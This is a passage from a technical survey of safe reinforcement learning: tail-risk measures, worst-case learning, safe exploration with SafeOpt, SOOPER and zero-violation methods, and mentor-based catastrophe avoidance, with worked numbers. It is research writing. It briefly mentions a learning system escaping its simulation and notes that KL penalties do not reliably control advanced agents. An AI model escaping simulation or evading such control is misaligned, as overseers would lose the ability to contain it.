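The two methods define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues rank responses to many prompts together, so the worst ones come mostly from the hardest prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt separately and then average over prompts. This averaging means that very safe responses to 99 prompts can offset terrible ones to the hundredth, much as safe episodes offset unsafe ones in a weak violation. An operator worried about a rare kind of request would want Chaudhary and colleagues' definition, while Liu and colleagues' would suit one worried about an occasional bad response to an ordinary request.

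Tail measures are also used in language models for purposes other than reducing harm. *RiskPO* (2025) gives extra weight to low-scoring results when training models to reason, to improve the models where they still fail.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) avoids choosing an α by constraining the whole distribution of harm. The new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm, so its CVaR is no higher than the reference model's at every α. But the standard is relative, so if the reference model gives a disastrous response once in 10,000 conversations, the new one may do so just as often.

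## Worst single failure and limits that must always hold

However small α is, CVaR averages over a share of outcomes, so harms of very different sizes can give the same average. The worst single failure instead scores a learner by the largest harm in any one episode. A safety rule based on it requires that this harm never exceed a limit b.

### Three meanings of "worst"

"Worst" can mean the worst harm that has happened, the worst that could happen under the current policy, or the worst anyone can imagine.

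The policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm of 60 in each episode, and no harm otherwise, has a 63% chance of causing that harm at least once in 1,000 episodes. The worst harm observed is 60 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so two copies of the same policy can get completely different scores. The worst harm observed also never goes down, so a system that has run for a year will tend to look worse than an identical one that has run for a week.

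The worst possible harm under this policy is 60 from the start, whatever happens. The score excludes only outcomes with zero probability, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts the same as 1 in a trillion. The score is therefore useless when every outcome has a positive probability. If harm follows a bell curve, for example, the worst possible harm is infinite for every policy. A language model normally picks each fragment of text at random, and every fragment has a positive probability. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely fragments, the model could produce any text, so a carefully trained model scores the same as an untrained one.

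The worst conceivable harm depends on what a system can do, however unlikely it is to do it. Any car that can reach 100 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so a good driver, a bad driver and a self-driving system all get the same score. The score improves only if someone removes a capability, for instance by limiting the car's speed. The score can help an operator decide what equipment a system should control, but it can't show which of two training methods is safer.

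### Learning from one disaster

Du and colleagues studied the second meaning, the worst possible harm under a policy, as the limit of iterated CVaR when α goes to 0. They call it worst-path learning and trace the aim to work by Heger in 1994. The learner plans backward from the last step as usual, but a minimum replaces the average over next states:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{s'}V_{h+1}(s').$$

Here s′ ranges over every state that action a can lead to, and the value is the lowest total reward that could follow.

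The MaxWP algorithm estimates each action's value by taking the minimum over the next states it has seen so far, then picks the action with the highest estimate. It needs no bonus for uncertainty. Leaving outcomes out of a minimum cannot lower it, so an estimate may be too high but never too low. If an action looks better than it is, the learner keeps picking it until the missing outcome occurs, which permanently lowers the estimate.

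Regret here is the best achievable worst-case reward minus that of the policy in use, added up over episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, and apart from a constant factor, it never exceeds

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{H}{v(s,a)\,p(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{SA}{\delta},$$

where p is the probability of the rarest next state after action a, and v is the smallest nonzero chance, under any policy, of taking that action in that state during an episode. T doesn't appear in the formula, so regret stops growing, whereas regret against the best average has to keep growing at least as fast as ln T. An average depends on how often each outcome occurs, and a learner never knows that exactly. A minimum depends only on which outcomes are possible, and one sighting proves that an outcome is possible. The learner may have to wait for that sighting, since an outcome with probability p takes 1/p tries to appear on average,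 and about 4.6/p tries to appear with 99% certainty.

A worst-path learner may have to cause a disaster before it learns to avoid one. Suppose reward is minus harm, option A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of 60, and option B always causes a harm of 0.1. The learner picks A until somebody suffers the harm of 60, which takes about 1,000 episodes on average, and then switches to B for good. That is still better than seeking the best average, which would mean staying with A because its average harm is only 0.06. But if 60 stands for a death, the worst-path learner is almost certain to cause one. With 20 options like A, it would cause 20 deaths before settling on B.

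Infrequent updates make this worse. If a million episodes pass between updates, option A causes about a thousand harms of 60 each before any of them can change the policy. The learner also can't determine when it has enough data, because an outcome that hasn't occurred could be impossible or just very rare. For this reason, Du and colleagues left open the problem of certifying the best worst-path policy after a limited number of episodes.

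### Expanding a safe set

A learner that must avoid even the first disaster has to rule out actions it has never tried, which requires knowledge from another source. Researchers call this safe exploration. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines it as requiring every policy used during learning to be safe, not just the final one. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a bound on cumulative violation doesn't imply this.

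The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015. Its uses include tuning robot controllers and deep brain stimulation (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*).

Suppose a machine has one dial, and its harm at setting x is an unknown function g(x) that must stay at or below b. The operator supplies at least one safe setting and a smoothness constant L, the most that harm can change per unit of the dial. After each test, a statistical model gives an upper confidence bound u(x) on the harm at every setting. SafeOpt then certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies

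$$u(x)+L\,|x-x'|\le b.$$

Let the limit and L both be 1. At the starting setting of 2.0, the upper bound on harm is 0.5, so every setting from 1.5 to 2.5 is safe. The learner tests 2.5 and gets an upper bound of 0.7, which extends the safe range to 2.8. A test at 2.8 gives 0.85 and extends it to 2.95. The steps get smaller as harm approaches the limit. If harm exceeds 1 between 3 and 4 and then falls back below it, the learner never crosses that stretch, even if the best setting is 5.

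SafeOpt chooses its next test from the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. It tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several limits that are separate from the reward. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tested meets every limit and the learner comes close, after finitely many tests, to the best setting it can safely reach. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that the best safe setting overall may be one this learner can't safely reach. Its algorithm avoids the problem by requiring more safe settings at the start.

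Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone. In one experiment, the algorithm tuned two controller settings for a one-meter move. The range it searched included settings certain to cause a crash, but it made 30 test flights without trying an unsafe setting and found a controller that was smoother and faster than the initial one. In another experiment, it raised the drone's speed around a circle from 1 to 1.8 meters per second while keeping tracking error and rotation within their limits.

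### Handing over to a cautious policy

In a task with many steps, an action may do no harm itself but leave no safe way to continue. A car that can no longer avoid a wall is already unsafe, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet. Fallback methods therefore check whether a policy known to be safe could still take over after the next action.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on stored data. Before each action, it adds the harm done so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if the learner took the action and the cautious policy then took over. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty in the learner's model of the environment along the way. If the total is below the budget, the learner acts. Otherwise, the cautious policy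 does.

Suppose the budget is 10 and harm so far in the episode is 4. If the forecast is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the learner may proceed. In a less familiar situation the penalty might be 4, which brings the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

The learner improves its policy in a simulation based on the data collected so far. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid handovers where it can safely do better itself. A bonus for uncertain situations leads it to collect data that makes later forecasts less pessimistic. Under the method's assumptions, expected harm stays within budget in every episode with high probability, and regret grows roughly as √T.

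Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires, with the controller choosing an action 60 times a second. Over five training runs, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the measured harm stayed within its limit throughout. In simulation, SOOPER met the limits on all five tasks where the cautious policy had been trained under different physical conditions. But the simulated results mostly use averages over 128 runs, and the limit applies to expected harm, so a single run could exceed it without counting as a failure.

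### Zero violations of an average

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, guarantee zero violation with high probability in a CMDP with finitely many states. Their learner also starts with a cautious policy, whose expected harm c₀ is below the budget b. For unfamiliar actions, it estimates both reward and harm as higher than the evidence suggests. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated harm is within budget. At first even the cautious policy's estimated harm is over budget, so the learner uses that policy until the estimate falls below the midpoint between c₀ and b. With high probability, no episode's policy exceeds the budget, and regret grows only as √T.

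The initial phase, when the learner may only follow the cautious policy, can last longer than the deployment. The pessimistic estimate adds (1 + HS)√(Z/n) to the harm at each step, where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term. With five steps, 20 states, four actions and 95% confidence, these additions still total at least 2.7 per episode after a million episodes. If the harm budget is 0.5 and the cautious policy has an expected harm of 0.25, the total must fall below 0.125 before the learner may try anything else, which would take roughly half a billion episodes.

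Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for an operator who knows that a cautious policy exists but not what it is. It uses a shrinking safety margin and keeps total violation below a constant. But that bound applies only to the weak sum, and the algorithm exceeds the budget early on.

Finding a final policy with zero violation takes more episodes than finding one with a small permitted violation, even if violations during learning don't count. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes needed in each case. The bound for zero violation is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ measures how far the safest policy stays under the budget. With five steps and ζ = 0.25, the factor is 400, ignoring logarithmic terms.

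Similar methods now exist for language models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every version of the model that runs during training to meet its harmlessness limits. This includes the slightly altered versions that the algorithm runs to find out which changes would help. The training objective is

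$$\text{helpfulness}+\eta\sum_i\ln(\text{margin}_i),$$

where margin i is the distance between average harmlessness and the i-th limit, and η sets the weight of the safety term. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the model away from the limit, and the algorithm keeps each update small enough not to jump across. In tests on an artificial problem and a language-model task, all margins stayed positive. A primal-dual method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best achievable reward. The theory is far from practical for large models. One term in the bound on human judgments grows 256-fold each time the permitted error halves, and another grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters.

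All these guarantees limit expected harm, so a budget of 0.08 allows the policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing harm of 60. Only a budget of zero excludes every such policy. Harm can't be negative, so its expected value is zero only if harm has no chance of occurring. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends this zero budget for cases such as car accidents or damage to an expensive robot. But Liu and colleagues' method needs a cautious policy with expected harm strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero. Pessimistic estimates can't help either, because no finite number of harmless episodes brings them to exactly zero.

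### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantees depend on what the operator knows before learning starts.

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting, a smoothness constant, a limit on the complexity of the harm function and a limit on measurement noise |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A cautious policy within budget, smoothness constants, a limit on the complexity of the environment and the form of the noise |
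| Zero-violation CMDP (Liu and colleagues) | A cautious policy with room to spare and a limit on noise |
| Safe training from feedback (Chen and colleagues) | A starting model within every limit, smoothness constants and how raters' judgments relate to harm |

Suppose that harm in the dial example is 0.6 at 2.5 and rises by 3 per unit between 2.5 and 2.8, instead of by at most 1 as assumed. SafeOpt would still certify 2.8, where harm is 1.5. If the operator cautiously sets L = 10, the first test certifies only 0.05 in each direction. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that L is typically unknown and that worst-case values are usually too large to let the safe set expand. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the operator cannot simply measure L first, because those measurements would also have to be safe.

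The confidence bounds matter just as much. SafeOpt's statistical model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar results. For each setting it produces an estimate and a standard deviation σ, and the upper bound is the estimate plus βσ. The β that the theory requires is often so large that engineers use a constant such as 2 instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this in their drone experiments, so the 30 safe flights are evidence that the constant works but don't test the theoretical guarantee.

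Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated problem with β = 2, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. When they computed β correctly, no runs did. Computing β requires an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown function. When they set this bound too low, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the stated guarantee allowed only 1%, or 100. They know of no way to derive the bound from the kind of knowledge an engineer would have.

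Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies a setting x′ if

$$y+E+L\,|x-x'|\le b,$$

where y is the harm measured at a tested setting x and E is the largest possible measurement error. If L and E are correct, every test is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process now only helps choose which safe setting to test, so errors in it can slow learning but can't cause harm. There is no proof that LoSBO explores well, though it did in the experiments. And a faulty sensor can still defeat it. If E is 0.1 but the sensor reads 0.4 when the true harm is 0.9, LoSBO certifies settings up to 0.5 away, where harm could reach 1.4.

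The method can also measure the wrong thing. In another drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues at first limited only the error in the drone's position. Very aggressive settings kept that error small, so the algorithm classified them as safe. But these settings also amplified sensor noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. They then added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings.

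An unsafe fallback may be the worst error, because the learner relies on it when uncertainty is high. A fallback policy trained in a simulator without wet floors may be the wrong one to use when a robot starts to slip. The practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, so it may not detect a danger that none of them predicts.

### Is maximin too cautious?

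Decision theorists use the term maximin for the rule of choosing the action with the best worst outcome. Critics usually object that it ignores probability. Suppose one treatment cures almost everyone but has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing harm of 60, while another always causes harm of 59. Maximin picks the second. Du and colleagues' formula also ignores probability by design, since it uses only the set of possible outcomes. Maximin also can't rank options that share the same worst outcome. If a patient might die under every treatment, and also without treatment, all the options tie.

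SafeOpt has a version of this problem, in which the learner gets stuck. Fiedler and colleagues recommend such methods only where any violation would be very serious. If a robot's crash only spoils one test, they suggest an algorithm that allows a few crashes, because bolder exploration may lead to a better final policy.

Defenders of a strict limit reply that weighing harm by its probability requires a trustworthy estimate of that probability. If a harm of 60 million has a chance somewhere between zero and 1 in a million, its expected value could be anywhere from 0 to 60, and the data may never narrow that range. If harm has no upper limit, the expected value may not be finite. *SB-TRPO* adds that any positive budget relies on an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. The amount of violation a learner needs to make progress also varies greatly between tasks, so engineers may choose a budget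 because training works with it rather than because anybody has judged the risk tolerable.

That is a good reason not to let training needs set the budget, but it doesn't make a budget of zero achievable. For example, a car would have to stay parked to have no chance of an accident. Maximin is most convincing when at least one option has a tolerable worst outcome, choosing it means giving up little, and nobody can estimate the chance of disaster under the others. These conditions may hold for a robot that can always return to a cautious policy, but they usually don't hold for a choice between two risky treatments.

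In practice, most of the methods above don't guarantee that a limit will never be broken either. SafeOpt's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, so with δ = 1%, a company that tunes 1,000 robots separately could see unsafe tests on about ten of them without contradicting the guarantee. LoSBO has no δ, but someone still has to decide how sure to be of L and E before the first test.

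## The chance of ever causing irreparable harm

In what Plaut and colleagues call the Heaven or Hell problem, a learner has two possible actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. It can't find out by experiment, because the first action it tries permanently determines its reward.

No algorithm can do well in every such world. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the learner takes the first action with probability p. Expected regret over T steps is about pT if that action leads to Hell and about (1 − p)T if it leads to Heaven. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so in one of the two worlds regret grows in proportion to T. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, adds that algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap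 they encounter.

Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from its mistakes, and safe-set methods start from something the operator already knows is safe. Without either, the learner needs information it can't safely get by acting, and one way to get it is to ask somebody.

### Why a falling average is not enough

Suppose a learner's chance of causing a catastrophe in episode t is 0.1/√t. That is 10% in the first episode, 1% in the hundredth and 0.1% in the ten-thousandth. Over 10,000 episodes the average is about 0.2%, and it keeps falling toward zero. Yet the chance of getting through all 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe is about 2 in a billion.

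The chance of survival depends on the total of these risks, not their average. When each risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is roughly $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is their sum. Here $s$ is about 20, so the chance of survival is about 2 in a billion. If each unit of risk counts as a unit of lost reward, this learner's regret is about 0.2√T, which would be a good result in a bandit problem.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, replaces the sum of rewards with a product. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance that the learner's action in episode t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of surviving the whole deployment. The comparator is a mentor, and regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's:

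$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}}-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

If the mentor would survive with a probability of 99% and the learner with 98%, regret is 0.01.

Multiplying the payoffs helps only if no one then averages the result. Barman and co-authors earlier proved regret bounds for the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the T-th root of their product. In the example above, the geometric mean is 99.8%, even though the product is 2 in a billion.

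Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T, the planned length of the deployment, grows. A learner can't undo a 1% risk it has already taken by carrying on, so it has to limit risk from the start. It knows T in advance, so a learner that will run for a million episodes follows stricter rules from the first episode than one that will run for a thousand.

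### What the learner can find out

The learner never observes $\mu_t$. This matches reality, where people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner gets information only from a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do with the current input. The learner takes that action and remembers it. The number of questions must be sublinear in $T$, so the share of episodes in which the learner asks shrinks as $T$ grows.

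To avoid asking the mentor every time, the learner has to apply old answers to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the mentor took some action at input x′, taking the same action at input x adds at most L‖x − x′‖ to the risk of catastrophe, compared with what the mentor would do at x. L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. A 3-millimeter spot and a 3.1-millimeter spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, describing spots by size alone would break the assumption, but a description that placed the two spots far apart could still satisfy it. The learner only needs to know how far a new input lies from the relevant old ones, not the full description.

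This assumption is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any learner whose number of questions is sublinear in T has worst-case regret approaching the maximum of 1. In the worst case, then, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

The proof draws inputs evenly from the range 0 to 1, cuts that range into equal sections and gives the learner two actions. In each section, one action is always safe. The other action's risk is zero at the section's edges and rises toward the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the always-safe action can change from one section to the next, so the learner can't use the mentor's answers in one section to work out which action is always safe in another.

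With a million episodes, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the learner has to guess in them. It picks the wrong action about 450,000 times, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the learner's chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The construction needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than episodes. With a million sections, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that a learner that guessed every time would still have about an 88% chance of surviving.

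### Follow a learned policy, but ask about unfamiliar inputs

The mentor in that proof follows an arbitrary pattern with thousands of independent pieces. Real mentors usually follow simpler rules. For example, a driver might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance c. The learner doesn't know c, but every answer from the driver rules out many possible values.

To get a positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They measure complexity by VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. The braking rules have VC dimension 1, because none of them brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a near one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the environment can't concentrate its inputs on a few points. If the environment is an opponent that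 can choose every input, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. The braking rules have infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always present a distance at which the learner doesn't yet know whether to brake.

The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weight. In each episode, it does the following:

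1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the input, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. This is a version of Hedge, a standard method for learning whose advice to follow.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. It then finds the nearest stored input at which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a threshold r, the learner asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it. If not, it takes the proposed action.

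The third step compares only inputs with the same action. Knowing that the mentor braked for an obstacle at 20 meters doesn't show that it would be safe to keep going at 21.

The regret bound multiplies the number of mistakes by the most that any one of them can add to the risk. Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions low. The familiarity check limits the damage, because the mentor took the same action within a distance r, so by local generalization it adds at most Lr to the risk. If n numbers describe each input, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, there are about $Tr^n$ mistakes, so regret is about $Tr^{n+1}$. Setting r to $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ gives

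$$\text{regret}\approx T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{questions}\approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

For a million episodes and L = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Dimensions of the input | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 720,000 |

In one dimension, the learner asks the mentor in a tenth of all episodes and is about one percentage point less likely to survive than the mentor. In ten dimensions, it asks in 72% of episodes, and its survival probability may still be 50 points lower than the mentor's. It makes only about two mistakes, but each may add 27 points to the risk because the nearest stored answer can be far away. Spacing the answers as closely as in one dimension would take on the order of $10^{40}$ of them.

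A longer deployment lowers the regret bound, but very slowly if inputs have many dimensions. Halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes in one dimension and about two million times as many in ten. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take $10^{42}$ episodes. A car or a medical assistant surely needs more than ten numbers to describe its situation, so the theorem shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but we can't conclude much from it about any real deployment.

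If a mentor spends a minute on each question, 100,000 questions take about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and 720,000 take 12,000 hours.

### From survival to reward

A delivery robot that never leaves its charger is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so it can score well on the product objective, which doesn't count deliveries. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues adds reward. Its learner makes a single run without resets, so T now counts the steps in that run. Some steps are irreversible, and there may be infinitely many situations. As before, the learner doesn't observe its rewards and learns only by asking.

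The proof splits regret into state-based regret, which is what the learner loses by being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and action-based regret, which is what it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in its current situation. A learner in Hell has only state-based regret, since every action there is equally bad.

A guarantee against catastrophe limits both. The algorithm never sees the payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One such definition is drifting into situations that the mentor would have avoided. A learner that drifts loses at most the whole reward of the run, which is at most T if the reward per step is at most 1. If the chance of drifting is q, the expected loss is at most about qT. For the average loss per step to go to zero, q must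 also go to zero, which subconstant regret ensures.

The resulting bounds on regret and on questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps in one dimension, they come to about 32,000 units of reward, out of a possible million, and 32,000 questions. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000. In one dimension, the later algorithm needs a third as many questions as the earlier one to avoid catastrophe, but its survival probability may be three percentage points below the mentor's instead of one.

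Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where some mistakes are permanent. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One improvement they suggest is to start with recorded demonstrations, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole range of situations by answering questions.

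### Earlier ways of getting a warning

Earlier researchers also gave the learner some source of warnings, but they made different assumptions about it.

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. A judge can decide whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, even an invented one, so training can begin before the learner has acted in the world. The learner has no time to consult the judge during a real episode, and a single catastrophic record counts as complete failure.

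Before each episode, the learner goes through every possible environment in simulation. Whenever the judge finds a catastrophe, the learner adds that record to its training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. With a competent learner, this process is certain to finish, but the search takes exponential time. Christiano's practical substitute is an adversary, a second system that learns to construct situations in which the learner fails. He sees serious problems with this approach and doubts that it can work on its own.

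Christiano also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic record in any environment. A commenter objected that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environment will produce the bad outcome whatever the learner does. The judge therefore has to assess decisions. Christiano's definition does specify a catastrophically bad decision, but such a decision is hard to recognize when the learner is more capable than the judge. For powerful systems, Christiano proposes a team of humans and AI systems as the judge.

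*Online Learning 2*, a forum post that describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, separates learning from deployment. During learning, catastrophic choices do no harm because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate them. During deployment, the learner must use an option that almost always avoids catastrophe.

Dangerous inputs may be rare. If one input in a million is dangerous, a learner that tests inputs at random needs about a million tests to find one. The post instead has the learner draw its tests from a guess about where the danger lies. The guess needs only a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every dangerous input at least a fixed fraction of its proper weight. If that fraction is a hundredth, at least one test in a hundred hits a dangerous input. According to the post, it is doubtful that anyone could find such a guess for every option, and failures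 in the first phase stop being harmless if the system can escape its simulation.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can let an advisor choose any action. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of acting optimally in every state. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it picks one according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes a planned action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action. Otherwise it delegates. Because the advisor never enters a trap, the learner stays safe as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis.

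Kosoy's learner approaches the best achievable reward even if the advisor usually picks mediocre actions, and it asks for advice far less often. Ignoring all other factors, if later rewards are discounted so that the learner effectively looks about a million steps ahead, regret is of order 32,000 and the learner delegates only about 32 times. But those other factors include the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses the regret bound reaches a million, the most a learner could lose. The analysis also requires a finite number of states, whereas a car never meets exactly the same traffic twice.

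*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows environments of almost any kind. Its agent starts with a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict what follows each action, and updates the probability of each from experience. It keeps the most probable models, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. If it estimates that the mentor could do much better than this, it is likely to let the mentor act.

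The safety proof uses a hypothetical model that matches the real world until some event E happens, after which all reward is zero forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the hypothetical model among those it considers, and causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will therefore prefer another action or defer to the mentor. Nobody has to define E in advance or even recognize it.

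With high probability, then, the agent never causes an event that hasn't happened before, provided the event isn't too complex to compute. The chance that this fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If the twin starts at 1 in 10,000, 95% pessimism guarantees nothing, and keeping the chance below 1% takes 99.9999% pessimism. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help by raising the probability of the truth and its twin together.

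The agent still learns to outperform its mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to favor the first. But the proof doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid an unprecedented cure as much as an unprecedented disaster. The ideal agent also needs far more computation than any computer could provide, and its performance guarantees hold only in the limit.

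| Approach | Source of warnings | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A judge of real and invented records | A policy that is never catastrophic; a search that finds every danger | No catastrophe after an exhaustive search; none for the practical version |
| *Online Learning 2* | Harmless failures before deployment | A partly correct guess about where the danger lies; an option with no risk | A nearly optimal option after a limited number of tests |
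| Kosoy | An advisor who takes over | An advisor who never enters traps; finitely many states and hypotheses | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | Pessimism, plus a mentor who takes over | The truth is among the world-models; unlimited computing power | The mentor's performance in the limit; rarely the first to cause an event |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor who shows what to do | A reliable measure of similarity; a mentor policy from a known, simple class | Close to the mentor's performance, at a stated rate |

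Plaut and colleagues' approach requires knowing when two situations are alike, but not a list of possible worlds or the computation to update beliefs about them. Its requirement seems easier to approximate, since engineers already build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but a detector that is usually right doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

### When the mentor is wrong

Low regret means that the learner is nearly as safe as the mentor, but the mentor may not be safe. Suppose the mentor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each episode. Over a million episodes, its chance of never causing one is about 0.005%. Regret can't exceed that figure, so even a learner certain to cause a catastrophe would have almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to deploy the system.

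Occasional slips by the mentor are a different problem, because they break the model's assumption that the mentor always does the same thing with the same input. Suppose a tired mentor once gives a dangerous answer. The learner stores it and treats the same action as safe for every input within the threshold distance. In the one-dimensional example, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 200 of a million episodes fall within that distance. If the learned policy proposes the action there, the learner could repeat the mistake many times. An engineer could ask several people before storing an answer, but that would require even more questions.

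A mentor may also be good at acting but bad at judging. Cohen and Hutter warn about schemes in which a mentor watches and steps in, because someone who would never stumble into a complicated failure may still not recognize the actions that lead to it. Having the mentor act instead of approve actions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a surgeon who takes over halfway through an unfamiliar procedure may do worse than one who has operated from the start.

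Developers who don't have enough mentors might use a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, and penalize the learner for straying too far from those predictions, much as RLHF keeps a language model close to the original. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy. Such a predictor is therefore a poor replacement for a mentor when the agent is advanced, which is when the stakes are highest.

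### When the learner doesn't notice that it should ask

The familiarity check keeps mistakes from being catastrophic. In the one-dimensional example, the learner makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk. If the detector wrongly accepts an unfamiliar input in 1% of those cases, about one mistake per deployment has no limit on the risk it adds, and one such mistake is enough for a catastrophe.

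Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one remains a major open problem. The learner must also observe everything relevant to its situation. A patient with an undisclosed allergy may look just like a thousand earlier patients, so the learner would have no reason to ask for help.

A better learned policy can't make up for irreparable harm. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the learner must make no mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that no learner can achieve this with a sublinear number of questions, even when the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs aren't chosen to cause mistakes.

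### When help comes too late

In all the models with a mentor or advisor, help arrives before the next action has any effect. But a car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 60 meters if its driver takes two seconds to respond to a request for help. In such a system, the learner must ask while it can still wait safely, so it has to notice when it is approaching an unfamiliar situation.

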